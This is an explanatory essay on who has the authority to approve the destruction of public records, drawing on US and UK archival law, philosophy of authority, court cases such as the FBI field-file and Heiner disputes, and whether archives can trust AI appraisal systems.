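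Under the Santa Clara Principles, which a group of academics and campaigners drew up in 2018, companies that delete a user's post should tell the user which rule it broke and how they found the violation. That helps uploaders who are alive and see the notice, but historians need something more like the outline that the Illinois archivists kept of every email they discarded. A platform could log each removal, recording the date, the rule, whether software or a person decided, who requested it, and whether a copy survives. It could release totals immediately and open the entries to researchers later, with the names left out. The log would take up almost no space compared with the videos, and an investigator who knew that a video had existed could at least ask for it before the company erased the last copy.

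## What gives anyone the right to decide?

YouTube can delete a video because it owns the servers and the uploader accepted its terms. A government department keeps records on the public's behalf, so it needs a better justification for destroying them. Good judgement alone does not give anyone that right. A retired historian might choose which files to keep better than the department's staff do, but that would not entitle him to break in and shred the rest. Officials who do have the right to approve deletions can still make foolish choices.

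The right to decide therefore has to come from something other than skill. For government records, it usually comes from a law that specifies who proposes a deletion, who checks it and who approves it.

### Asking permission in Washington

An American federal agency may not destroy records without the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives and Records Administration. General schedules already give that approval for many common types of record. For the rest, the U.S. Code's *Lists and schedules of records to be submitted to the Archivist* requires the agency to submit lists or schedules of records that seem not to have enough administrative, legal, research or other value to keep.

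According to NARA, an appraiser then questions the agency's staff, may ask to see examples of the records, and sends the schedule to colleagues who would look after them. The appraiser can ask for changes, but NARA and the agency must agree on them. She then writes a report explaining why the proposal is appropriate. If the agency wants to destroy records that no schedule has covered, or to shorten the time it keeps records, NARA publishes a notice and the public has 45 days to comment. NARA publishes a single reply to the comments, and the Archivist makes the final decision. A simple schedule usually takes up to six months, and a complex one can take more than a year.

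One such notice, NARA's *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2026), appeared on 21 April and listed seven schedules. Three came from the Bureau of Prisons and covered its systems for discipline, food and medication. Another covered NARA's own requests for permission to destroy records. According to NARA's *Request for Disposition Authority* (2026), Edward Forst, then the acting Archivist, approved that schedule on 15 July, 85 days after the notice.

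The Archivist approves the destruction of a type of record, including records that "may accumulate" later, so an approval in 2026 can cover a medication log written in 2031. Agencies must follow the approved schedule, but they may not destroy anything needed for a lawsuit or a pending freedom of information request, according to NARA's *About the National Archives*. NARA withdraws an approval if destruction would harm the government's interests or individual rights.

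### Selecting records in London

In Britain, the Public Records Act 1958 makes each department responsible for choosing which of its records to preserve. The Keeper of Public Records, who is also chief executive of the National Archives, guides and supervises the work. The National Archives' *Records collection policy* groups the selection criteria under four headings: the government's main policies and actions, its structures and decision-making, its dealings with citizens, and its dealings with the physical environment. The policy includes case files that add substantially to public knowledge of people and communities and excludes routine ones, so an official has to judge which files qualify.

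Under an odd rule in the Act, a department must destroy rejected records unless a minister approves another way to dispose of them, such as giving them to a museum. A department that wanted to keep a random sample of its rejected records would probably have to treat the sample as selected.

Neither this part of the Act nor the collection policy lets the public comment before a department destroys anything. An advisory council reviews requests to hold records back from transfer or close them to readers, so outside scrutiny mostly concerns secrecy. The National Archives' *PRA FAQs* add that the Act does not cover local authorities, so a British city closing its welfare office would follow other rules.

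### What the procedures provide

Both procedures begin with a mandate from an elected legislature. Under the U.S. Code's *Officers* (2023), the President appoints the Archivist with the Senate's consent, based solely on professional qualifications and without regard to political affiliation. The President may dismiss the Archivist, but must give Congress the reasons.

Someone can hold this mandate without being an archivist. Fayaz (2026), in *Marco Rubio drops one of his job titles, while still juggling*, reports that President Trump dismissed Archivist Colleen Shogan in February 2025 and gave the job to his secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Federal News Network's *Marco Rubio out as acting head of National Archives* (2026) reports that Rubio held it for nearly a year alongside his other posts, then passed its duties to an adviser. The Senate confirmed a permanent successor, Bradford Wilson,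 on 7 August 2026. His career summary in NARA's *Bradford P. Wilson Confirmed by U.S. Senate as 12th Archivist of the* (2026) lists university and policy posts, but none in an archive. If these appointments were lawful, the appointees had the same power to approve a schedule as a career archivist. The appraisers who advise them provide most of the skill in the system.

Professional standards can't give anyone the right to decide either. *Applying AI to digital archives* (Jaillant and Rees, 2022) lists integrity, impartiality, objectivity and privacy among the principles in archivists' codes of ethics. Such codes govern how archivists do their job, but the profession wrote them for itself and can't use them to claim power over everyone else's records.

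The American procedure is stronger than the British one at giving reasons and notice. NARA publishes each proposed schedule with the appraiser's memorandum, whereas the British public gets general criteria and sometimes a department's account of its method, such as the one the Department for Education (2026) published in March. But the American notice describes each schedule in a single line, and readers have to open an online docket to learn more, which would probably be difficult for a prisoner whose disciplinary record is at stake.

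Someone must also answer for the decision. NARA permanently keeps a dossier on each appraisal, so a historian in 2090 should be able to find out who approved a schedule and why. In Britain, The National Archives publishes data on departments' compliance and reports to the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament, according to its *Public records system*.

Neither country requires a published reason for destroying a particular document. Clerks weren't asked to explain every deletion, so it would be unfair to reject a system just because it can't. But a clerk who applied a schedule mostly had to read a label and a date. The appraiser's memorandum explains why the rule is sensible. If deciding whether a document falls under the rule takes a great deal of judgement, the memorandum explains much less, because most of the choice is made after the rule is written.

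### Would a better judge have the right?

Even if an AI system chose records better than any archivist, it would not follow that the system should decide what to keep. That conclusion needs a further argument that whoever chooses best has the authority to choose. There are also reasons to doubt that anyone could prove that the system chooses better on files about which archivists reasonably disagree.

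The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally justified by the service it provides. A person has authority over someone else if following that person's instructions would help her act on the reasons she already has better than working things out for herself would. A records manager already has reason to keep what later readers will need. If she would keep more of it by following an AI system's instructions, Raz's test counts in favour of treating those instructions as binding.

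Raz holds that when an instruction binds an archivist, it replaces her own judgement of the case, and she doesn't weigh the two against each other. There is a practical reason for this. Suppose she is right about 90% of files and the system is right about 95%. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, the final decisions will always match her own judgement, so they will still be right only about 90% of the time.

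Raz's test gives an AI system less authority than it seems to. It applies person by person and subject by subject, so a specialist who reads Vietnamese might have no reason to defer to the system about Vietnamese letters, even if her colleagues do. Raz also excluded matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Few people, for example, would let an expert choose their friends, however good the results. A society's choice of what to remember may be partly such a matter, though that seems unlikely when the decision is whether to keep the fourth copy of a circular.

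In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't give someone the right to rule them. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation, but he still has to ask her. Estlund argues that a claim to rule others must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Claims based on superior wisdom tend to fail this test, because people can reasonably suspect the wise of biases that nobody has yet identified. The Grigg committee's treatment of family history suggests that this worry is realistic in appraisal.

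Central bankers, drug regulators and archivists already make decisions that bind people who never agreed to them, as defenders of expertise can point out, but a public process appointed these experts and can remove them. Estlund does think competence matters. Nobody wants to be governed by a coin toss, even though it is perfectly fair, and he defends democracy partly because it can do better than chance.

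A more awkward objection to Raz and Estlund is that they are mainly concerned with commands that people must obey, and deleting a file doesn't order anybody to do anything. But a historian who finds an empty shelf has still lost something that officials held for her and others, and she had no way to prevent it. So the archive needs a right to use its power over the records, even if it claims no right to be obeyed.

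The people who have the right to decide have a strong reason to use an accurate system. If a department refused a well-tested tool and lost twice as many valuable records as it had to, the public could fairly complain that the department had used its mandate badly, but that wouldn't mean the mandate had passed to the tool.

### Decisions that people can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to government through algorithms, or "algocracy". He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that complex algorithms can prevent both even when they give better results. He doubted that either refusing such systems or adapting to them would work. Refusing them gives up their benefits, and adaptations such as human review may fail because reviewers may be unable to follow what they are reviewing.

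An archivist's reasoning is not transparent either, and few citizens have ever taken part in appraisal, so Danaher's argument is weak if it compares software with an open debate about every file. It is stronger when applied to criteria. People can dispute a phrase in the Lexicon much more easily than a trained classifier's weights, so a department that switched to a classifier would make its criteria harder to dispute, even if hardly anyone had disputed them before.

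Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), distinguishes what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Good results address only the first. He argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell that the right people are using power in the right way, so those people have to explain their decisions, including the part that software played. They owe this explanation to the community as a whole, which matters for archives because the person who would have wanted a file may be dead or not yet born.

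A department can publish its whole rule for sorting an old shared drive before it deletes anything, because nobody can now reword a message from 1998. Explaining the rule does invite cheating when a system sorts current email. If officials know which words save an email from deletion, they can avoid those words when writing something embarrassing.

Another reply is that no one can fully explain a large model, but Lazar's argument does not seem to require a full explanation. A citizen who wants to know whether a department acted properly needs the rule, the name of whoever approved it, the tests, and an estimate of how many valuable records the system destroyed, but not an account of every calculation. However, if the rule is only "delete what the model rates as unimportant", the calculations are all there is to explain, and the department can't meet its duty by publishing the rule alone.

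### Who should be asked

Citizens have a say through the legislature and, in the United States, through public comment. This participation is limited, and the people who comment are unlikely to be typical. It is still appropriate for most government records, in which no citizen has a much greater stake than another.

The people named in a record have a greater stake. According to NARA's notice, the Archivist considers the rights of private people directly affected by the government's activities. Giving everyone named in a record a veto over keeping it would go too far, because a welfare file names the caseworker as well as the claimant, and the caseworker might want to destroy the evidence of how he treated her. The claimant's wishes should count for more, because she had no power over the record and he wrote it as part of a public job.

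Some records concern a whole community, whose members may disagree with the state about who owns them. Indigenous peoples have developed the case for community ownership furthest. For generations, governments, churches and researchers recorded their families, land and ceremonies, often without permission, and then controlled the records. In 1998, First Nations in Canada set out the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession of data about them. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" means that a people should govern data about itself, not merely be consulted by others who govern it.

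Canada's residential schools provide a hard case. For over a century, the government paid churches to run boarding schools that separated about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families. After a settlement in 2006, survivors brought some 38,000 claims of serious abuse through a confidential process, and many described things they had never told their relatives. The federal government wanted to treat the resulting documents as government records, which would let the national archive keep some of them. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a different arrangement, under which each survivor has until September 2027 to choose to preserve their own documents, and the rest are then destroyed.

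Almost any appraiser, human or machine, would mark these documents for permanent preservation, because their historical value was never seriously in doubt. A system that identified every historically valuable document would therefore have given the wrong instruction for every survivor who wanted her testimony destroyed. The decision depended on who had the right to make it, and reading the documents could not have settled that. Software could help find survivors and explain their options in their own languages, but it could not make the choice for them.

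Individual and collective claims can also conflict. OCAP gives control to First Nations as communities, while the Court left the decision to each survivor. A grandchild might later want to know what happened, and a nation might need the testimony to prove the scale of the abuse. Some survivors died before anyone asked them, and the Court accepted that some of them might have wanted their records preserved. But it thought destroying those records was a lesser injustice than disclosing what most claimants had expected to remain private.

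Communities also have to settle who speaks for them, and a council, the elders and the families concerned may not agree. Countries disagree internally too, so this doesn't justify an outside archive deciding alone. An archive should get a community's agreement before destroying recordings of its ceremonies or files about its members, and should ask before giving them to an AI system. Te Papa took a step in this direction when it consulted a curator of Māori knowledge about what its model could access. A government's own policy papers on Indigenous affairs are different because other citizens also need them to judge what the government did, though the community has a strong claim to see them and to object to their destruction.

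### Readers who do not exist yet

Future readers perhaps have the largest stake in what is preserved, but they have no way to express it. Somebody in 2090 will want to know how the city treated its poor, and may find that the files are gone. One could object that people who don't exist can't have claims, but it makes little difference that nobody can name this person today.

Voting does not protect future readers well. Present voters pay for storage but get none of the benefit those readers would, and present officials may not want future readers to see certain files. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016 to press their interests on public bodies. An archive could appoint someone similar to argue for keeping records that a department wants to destroy, although that person, like everyone else, would be guessing what future readers want.

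A better model may be the trustee, who looks after property for others and must not profit from her decisions about it. This suggests that the body that approves a deletion should be separate from the one the record might embarrass, which favours the American procedure over the British one. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) recounts that in 1977 the US Supreme Court approved of putting President Nixon's papers in the hands of "trusted and disinterested professionals". The Justice Department now disputes Congress's power over such papers. The trustee should also leave an account that the beneficiaries can read. Future readers can't comment within 45 days, but they can judge the decision later if the archive keeps the criteria, the reasons and some of what it rejected.

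### What approval of a rule can cover

At level 1, where a system sorts or summarises records for a person, nobody needs new authority to use it, because the records manager still decides under her existing mandate. The main exception is material that a community has not agreed to let a machine read.

At level 2, the system recommends deletions and an official decides. She must be able to give a reason of her own, other than that the model advised it. *AI Insights* requires retention rules to be in place before a department applies AI to its records, so the system can cite the rule behind each recommendation. A program can then check that the rule exists, as Watkins and Twist's program did. If no approved rule fits the record, the official should refuse the deletion or ask for a new rule.

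At Level 3, approval of a rule can replace approval of each deletion. American law allowed this long before AI. The Archivist approves schedules for records that don't yet exist, and clerks then carry them out. If the rule is "destroy medication logs after a fixed number of years", and the logs are dated and stored in one system, the Archivist can foresee nearly everything the approval will do, so it makes no moral difference whether a clerk or a program deletes the logs.

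An Archivist who approves a rule such as "destroy correspondence of no historical value" has not settled which letters will go, because whoever applies the rule will decide that. If a trained archivist applies it, the approving body at least knows her training and the criteria she is supposed to follow. If a model applies it, the approving body would also have to approve the instruction or training labels and examine the model's decisions on a sample before it could claim to have approved the outcome.

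Approving a rule, however precise, authorises only its correct application. Suppose an approved schedule for 50,000 welfare files requires the city to keep all 500 appeals and destroy the rest after seven years. A system that recognises 98% of appeals would destroy ten of them. Those ten are only 0.02% of the files, far below the Cabinet Office's 1% limit, but nobody approved destroying any appeals. A careless clerk who destroyed appeals would also be acting without authority, but someone would probably notice after fewer files. If the city wants to use the system, it should ask the approving body to accept a stated number of lost appeals and publish that number with the rule. Some people might then decide that 500 appeals are few enough to check by hand.

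Approval should also lapse when circumstances change enough, because a new model, a revised instruction or a different collection can produce different deletions under the same rule. NARA faces a related problem with paper-era schedules, and planned a draft rule for early 2026 on when agencies may apply previously approved schedules to digital records and when they must submit new ones. The approval should specifically require an agency to save the system's instructions and stated reasons. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports on guidance from August under which using AI does not by itself create a record that an agency must keep, so the agency could otherwise lose this evidence.

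At level 4, the system sets the criteria, so no one can approve them beforehand. A legislature could still give it the choice by law. That would provide a mandate of a kind, but the public could not comment on criteria that didn't yet exist, and the legislators could not give reasons for them. The system could legitimately draft a schedule instead. The agency would submit the draft, NARA would appraise it, the public would have its 45 days to comment, and the Archivist would approve or refuse it. Whenever the system revised its criteria, the agency would have to submit them again.

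## What have courts and inquiries said about destroyed records?

A US federal agency needs the Archivist's approval before it destroys records, but the approval doesn't prove that anyone looked at the records. People who object can ask a judge or an inquiry to find out who approved the destruction, what they examined first and what reasons they gave. The best-known disputes did not involve AI, but an official who lets software delete records could have to answer the same questions.

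### The FBI's field office files

In 1946 the US National Archives gave the FBI permission to destroy all the closed files in its field offices, on the theory that headquarters had the same material. In 1979 a group of historians, journalists, campaigners and people whom the FBI had investigated sued to stop the destruction. The federal judge Harold Greene found in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (1980) that for over thirty years no Archives employee had seen an FBI file. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director for most of that time, did not let outsiders see the files, and the archivists knew this and never asked. In 1978, after journalists and members of Congress took an interest, two or three archivists looked at parts of 76 files that FBI staff had chosen for them.

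Some archivists testified that they could judge the files without seeing any. Greene called this "wholly incredible". If they had looked, they would have learned that the theory behind the 1946 approval was wrong. Surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' exact words usually stayed in the field offices, which sent headquarters only summaries. On a given subject, the field offices typically held four or five times as much paper as headquarters. Field staff passed on what would help the FBI enforce the law, and nobody tried to save what a historian might want, or what a citizen might need to show that the FBI had violated her rights. Greene stopped the destruction on 10 January 1980 and ordered the Archives to write a proper plan.

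The government appealed, and Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983), in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster*, disagreed with Greene on one important point. They held that inspecting an agency's records is optional, because the law says the Archives "may" do it. But the Archives must examine every proposed schedule critically and reject any that doesn't meet the legal standard. The FBI's requests of 1975 and 1976, the longer of which ran to about 150 words, gave the Archives almost nothing to examine. In one, the FBI said the files no longer had enough value to keep, which merely repeated part of the legal test the Archives had to apply. In the other, it said headquarters had originals, duplicates or summaries, without explaining which records headquarters had in which form.

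The judges were willing to let the FBI destroy its raw investigative data if it gave "some reasoned justification" that took account of historians and of the people affected. They were less critical of a fuller schedule from 1977. Greene had thought its five criteria for keeping files too vague, but the appeal judges thought them sensible guidance. They faulted the schedule on three narrower grounds, including its failure to consider the legal rights of people the FBI had investigated.

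The government also argued that Congress had approved the 1946 schedule, but this did little to help its case because members of the responsible committee had admitted that for years they had no idea what they were approving.

### Sampling 25 million files

By early 1981 the two agencies had done almost nothing about Greene's order, so he gave them detailed instructions and a deadline. The appeal judges let him order inspections as a remedy in this case, though the law didn't generally require them. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes what followed. James O'Neill, who directed the appraisal, had testified in court that examining files before judging them was "preferable".

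His team of 17 faced an estimated 25 million case files, which the FBI had sorted into 214 classifications, mostly by type of crime. They examined nearly 18,000, about a third of them at headquarters and the rest in seven field offices. Only the archivists chose which files to examine. FBI staff helped take them off the shelves, but the archivists then kept the files under scrutiny or in their custody until the review was over. An archivist recorded each file's size, dates, subjects and types of document, and rated its research potential. A computer turned the results into a profile of each classification, and the team discussed the profiles before deciding what to keep.

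The sample was about one file in 1,400, enough to describe the whole collection but not every part of it. Nearly half the sampled files came from 33 classifications, leaving an average of about 50 for each of the others. If all 50 files from a classification were worthless, as many as 6% of the rest of that classification could still be valuable. Because the archivists knew that a sample might miss historically important cases, they wrote to some 600 scholars and advertised in journals for suggestions, and drew up a separate list of about 4,000 exceptional cases.

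Only 26.5% of the sampled files had any research potential. The best single predictor was a file's thickness, which software could measure without understanding the text. The team proposed keeping about 50,000 of the FBI's 300,000 cubic feet of records, and more than half of that came from the field offices. The Archives had not seen any of those offices' closed files when it gave the FBI permission to destroy them in 1946.

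O'Neill then checked his report and found 20 substantive errors in the schedule, which he corrected in January 1982. Greene accepted the schedule in September 1986. The National Archives later called the project the most elaborate and expensive appraisal in its history.

If nearly three-quarters of the files had no research potential, the FBI would have been right to destroy most of what it destroyed, at least for historians' purposes. The courts stopped it anyway because nobody had given an adequate reason for the choice. A department that defended an AI system only by citing its accuracy would be in a similar position. *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (1986), an article in *The American Archivist*, argues that archivists need to rethink putting the government's need for evidence ahead of the public's need for information, which was roughly the order Schellenberg had recommended.

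### Records of immigration detention

Nearly forty years later, another judge found a similar fault in an approval by the National Archives. According to the U.S. District Court's *CREW v. ICE Memorandum Opinion*, the Archives agreed in December 2019 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports migrants, could eventually destroy certain records it no longer needed, including files on sexual abuse and assault, reviews of deaths in custody, and files on detainees held apart from the others. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued, together with historians.

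This time the public could comment beforehand, and some people wrote that researchers would want the records. The Archives answered, in a passage of the opinion reproduced by Policy Commons, that classing records as temporary "does not mean" that they "lack any research use". That is true of temporary records in general, but it doesn't explain why these files had too little research value to justify keeping them.

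On 12 March 2021 the judge, Amit Mehta (2021), cancelled the approval for five of the series and sent them back to the Archives to consider their research value. He held that the Archives had acted arbitrarily because it had never evaluated that value or properly answered the people who raised it. He did not decide that the files deserved permanent preservation. If the Archives had studied the death reviews and given a good reason for destroying them, it might well have won.

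Mehta upheld the approval for one series, the reports on detainees who escaped. According to Law & Crime, nobody had commented that these would be useful for research. Mehta had little reason to fault the Archives for ignoring a comment that nobody had made, but a record's protection then depends partly on whether someone thinks of a use for it during the comment period, and a historian who becomes interested in escapes in 2060 will be too late to comment.

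### The Heiner papers in Queensland

In 1989 the head of Queensland's family services department appointed a retired magistrate, Noel Heiner, to investigate the management of the John Oxley Youth Centre, which held young offenders. A new government ended his inquiry early. In March 1990, after taking advice from the State Archivist and the government's lawyers, the cabinet decided to hand his papers to the Archivist for destruction under the state's archives law.

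*Senate directs shredding probe* (Griffith, 1994) reports that solicitors for Peter Coyne, the centre's acting director, had already sought the papers for a court case. The government argued that nobody had yet filed a writ and that the Archivist had approved the destruction. IDM's *Heiner revisited*, a critic's account, says that the state's Criminal Justice Commission and its chief prosecutor accepted this defence for years. Queensland's criminal code, however, makes it a crime to destroy a document to prevent its use as evidence, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. In March 2004, a Queensland court convicted a pastor of that crime for destroying a girl's diary before any case had begun, which badly weakened the government's argument about the writ.

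In 1994 an Australian Senate committee told the Criminal Justice Commission to justify closing its investigation of the Heiner affair. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Heiner Affair*, a federal House of Representatives committee later noted that there had been many investigations into papers that allegedly described mismanagement and child abuse, but none had been exhaustive. A Queensland commission on child protection was still examining the matter in 2013.

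How much the Archivist knew is disputed. Kevin Lindeberg, the union official who became the affair's main whistleblower after losing his job, says that she was misled. He is a party to the dispute, so his claim needs other support. Still, an archivist could read every page of the Heiner papers and find nothing about a letter that Coyne's solicitors sent afterwards. To approve the papers' destruction safely, she needed to know who else was asking for them, and the officials who wanted them destroyed were the people best placed to tell her.

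### Landing cards in Britain

Commonwealth citizens who had settled in Britain by the start of 1973 had the right to stay, but many had never needed papers to prove it. They became known as the Windrush generation, after a ship that brought several hundred people from the Caribbean in 1948. From 2012 the government made employers, landlords and others check people's immigration status. Some of the Windrush generation lost jobs or homes as a result, and the Home Office wrongly detained or deported others.

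In 2018 a former Home Office employee revealed that the department had destroyed thousands of landing cards recording when Windrush migrants had arrived, during an office move in 2010. The department replied that its UK Border Agency had made the decision and that the cards were not reliable evidence of residence (Casalicchio, 2018, *Fury over revelation that Home Office destroyed thousands of Windrush landing cards*). It also said that keeping them could have broken data protection law (STV News, *Windrush landing cards were destroyed by Home Office*).

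The department was right that a card from 1965 doesn't prove its owner stayed. But the legal test was whether someone had settled before 1973, so the date of arrival was half of what many people had to show. The information was also hard to replace, because the National Archives' passenger lists cover only ships that arrived up to 1960 and would not include someone who landed in 1965.

An appraiser in 2010 might reasonably have seen a basement full of routine slips about individuals, the kind of paper the Grigg committee had thought archives should not keep. He had no way to know about the checks that began two years later, but he could have asked the staff who worked with the cards. According to Civil Service World, the former employee says they warned managers that destroying the cards would make it harder for older Caribbean-born residents to prove their rights. If so, the agency had the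 information it needed and did not act on it.

No court is known to have ruled on the destruction of the Windrush landing cards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Windrush landing cards destruction* (2020) called the data protection questions largely unexplored. The law limits how long an organisation may keep personal information, but it also requires the organisation to guard against losing information people still depend on. Wendy Williams's official *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020) recommended, among other things, that the Home Office accept more outside scrutiny.

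### The American president's papers

American courts are now considering whether anyone outside the White House has a say in the destruction of a president's records. Since 1978 the Presidential Records Act has treated a president's official papers as public property, and a president who wants to destroy some of them must first ask for the Archivist's views. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*, the Justice Department issued an opinion on 1 April 2026 that the whole act is unconstitutional and that President Trump could choose whether to comply.

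Historians and a watchdog group, American Oversight, sued on 6 April. Their complaint, *AHA v. Trump As Filed Complaint* (American Historical Association, 2026), relies on a 1977 Supreme Court decision that Congress could put President Nixon's papers in the care of government archivists. They accuse the Justice Department of simply deciding that the Supreme Court was wrong.

On 20 May, Judge John Bates ordered much of the White House staff to obey the Presidential Records Act while the case continues. He found the act likely to be constitutional and saw a "substantial risk" that the White House was not complying (Charalambous and Mallin, 2026, *Judge orders Trump administration to comply with Presidential Records Act*). His order took effect on 26 May and covers the National Security Council and the president's advisers (American Oversight, 2026, *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump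 Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act*). It also covers documents on personal devices (Roll Call, 2026, *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act*). The historians sued because the new policy could allow papers to be destroyed, but Bates did not find that anyone had destroyed them.

The administration appealed. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) summarises its argument that keeping so many records burdens the White House and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly. Its supporters add that presidents controlled their own papers for about 200 years. The worry about frankness is reasonable, but it mostly concerns who will read the papers and when, and the act already lets a president close many of them for up to 12 years after leaving office. Later presidents also need the papers. John Bellinger, a legal adviser to George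 W. Bush's National Security Council, told the broadcaster that a written document is often the only record of what a foreign leader said to a president.

At a hearing on 16 October 2026, three appeal judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's power over his papers would end, according to *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026). Bates's order was still in force then, and no ruling is known to have followed the hearing.

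If the administration wins, a president could destroy his official papers without consulting anyone. Jenkinson trusted officials who weren't thinking about posterity, but a president probably thinks about it more than most other officials do.

### What archivists promise

The International Council on Archives, which represents national archives and archivists' associations, adopted a code of ethics in 1996. Under the code, archivists should protect the integrity of records as evidence and resist pressure from any source to conceal or distort facts. They should appraise records in the context that produced them, document their work on records, and be able to justify it. They should also respect privacy and the law, and never use their position to benefit anyone unfairly.

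The archivists who dealt with the FBI broke at least two of these rules. They had only the FBI's description of the files, so they could not appraise them in context, and they wrote down almost no reason for their decision, so they could not justify it. It is less clear that they gave in to pressure, since they expected a refusal and never asked. The ICE approval broke the duty to justify less seriously, because the Archives did give an answer, though it would have fitted almost any set of records.

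In the other cases, the code is less useful. Under it, Queensland's Archivist should have refused if she knew that the government wanted to keep the papers from a court, but the code couldn't help her find that out. It didn't apply to the Home Office's managers, who weren't archivists, and it doesn't bind presidents. The Council can't punish anyone who breaks it. The code is written for someone who can refuse, so it is much less useful if the law lets officials bypass the archivist.

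Following procedures can also fail to protect valuable records. The Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Details Lapses Leading to Loss of Key U.S. Scientific Papers* reports that in 1997 the National Archives destroyed about 4,200 scientific notebooks and 1.5 million pages from the Naval Research Laboratory, some of them about the development of radar and the early space programme. In *Naval Research Laboratory Records* (1998), John Carlin, then the Archivist, concluded after an inquiry that staff had followed the established procedures correctly but had still destroyed historically valuable records. He promised to change the procedures. Software following the same procedures would probably have destroyed the notebooks too, and sooner than the staff did.

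### Which of these standards could a machine meet?

Judges and investigators have mostly asked whether someone had examined the records, given real reasons, considered the people affected, and acted independently of the office that made the records. Software could do some of this better than the people in these cases did.

An AI system's clearest advantage is in inspecting records. If the FBI's files had been digital, a system could have compared every field office file with its counterpart at headquarters and listed what the summaries left out. The false theory of 1946 would not have lasted long. But the system would have needed access, and Hoover would presumably have refused it to a program as readily as to an archivist. The law also limited access. In their 1983 decision, Wald and colleagues held that archivists could inspect tax returns, grand jury papers and wiretap material only if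 the FBI's director or the president agreed. A system that is given only catalogue descriptions, as Te Papa's was, is not much better placed than an archivist reading a 150-word request.

A language model can also write a reason for each of a million files, which no archive has ever had the staff to do, but those reasons may still be inadequate. Describing every deleted file as "redundant, trivial or outdated" only restates the rule, as the FBI did in 1975. The judges wanted reasons that connected the facts to the choice, such as "headquarters has a full transcript of this recording, in this file". Software can write a reason like that, and a person can check it by opening the file.

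A model's explanation of its decision is more text that it has generated, and may not describe what made it choose. Courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, and won't supply better ones. An agency that had deleted records without saving its reasons could not run the model again after someone sued and submit the output as its reasons.

Considering the people affected is partly clerical work, and software could help a good deal with that part. It could match public comments to the records they concerned and show which series had attracted none, so that an archivist would think about the escape reports without waiting for a historian to mention them. It could also count how often staff consulted the landing cards, and check a list of lawsuits and requests for information before each deletion. The check would catch an honest oversight, but it would have saved the Heiner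 papers only if somebody had put Coyne's request on the list. The law leaves it to officials to weigh a claimant's need for a file against the cost of keeping it.

Whoever controls an AI system's instructions can change them, so the system is not independent merely because nobody can threaten it with dismissal. A classifier trained on the FBI's decisions would have kept what was useful to the FBI. O'Neill's team dealt with the same problem by choosing the files itself. A body that approves a deletion system could likewise choose the test files, have its own archivists label them, and keep the department that made the records from seeing the test in advance.

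## What would justify trust, and does human review provide it?

A body that tests a deletion system on files it chose learns only how the system handled those files. It must then decide whether to use the system on a million others that nobody has read. Officials tend to describe this as trusting the system and to reassure doubters that a person will check the results. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust software. There is better evidence on whether human checks work, because psychologists have spent decades studying how people check the work of machines.

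### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance, and most philosophers still start from that distinction. Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on her good will, accepting that she could do harm but not expecting her to. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, only relied on his habits, which were so regular that they used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. People can also keep relying after they stop trusting. Shoppers who learn that somebody poisoned food at the local shop may still buy there because they are counting on the new security guards.

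On Baier's account, one person trusts another with something and leaves her some discretion about how to care for it. People take this risk because they can't look after everything they value by themselves, though whoever looks after a thing is well placed to damage it. Archives fit this account closely, since nobody can appraise records without the power to discard them. But the discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. An archivist asked to remove duplicates would overstep in the same way if she also threw out letters she found dull, as would officials who let a system approved for applying criteria start to set them.

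The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate pays too much attention to how much people trust and too little to whether they should. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures don't help a patient decide whether to believe a particular doctor. The patient needs evidence that the doctor is honest, competent and reliable. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, add that people should judge whether an institution is trustworthy on specific matters. A historian might reasonably trust an archive to describe its collections fairly but not to choose which letters in Vietnamese to keep.

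Software can supply evidence of competence and reliability, but it is less clear what honesty would mean for it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Ryan was responding to a European Commission advisory group that had said AI systems should be trustworthy, as well as the people behind them. He grants that a system can be competent, and that people can have confidence in it and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But he says trust also requires that the trusted party could betray them, and that it acts from good will or from a commitment it can answer for. An office worker who finds the lift out of order is disappointed, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed.

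Ryan's practical worry is that calling an AI system trustworthy invites people to blame it for their own failures. If a self-driving car crashed because of faulty software, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to say that the car made its own decision. A department would be making a similar excuse if it told a claimant that its AI system had let her down, when its own officials had chosen the system and approved the deletions. Ryan does not object to trusting those officials or the department as a whole.

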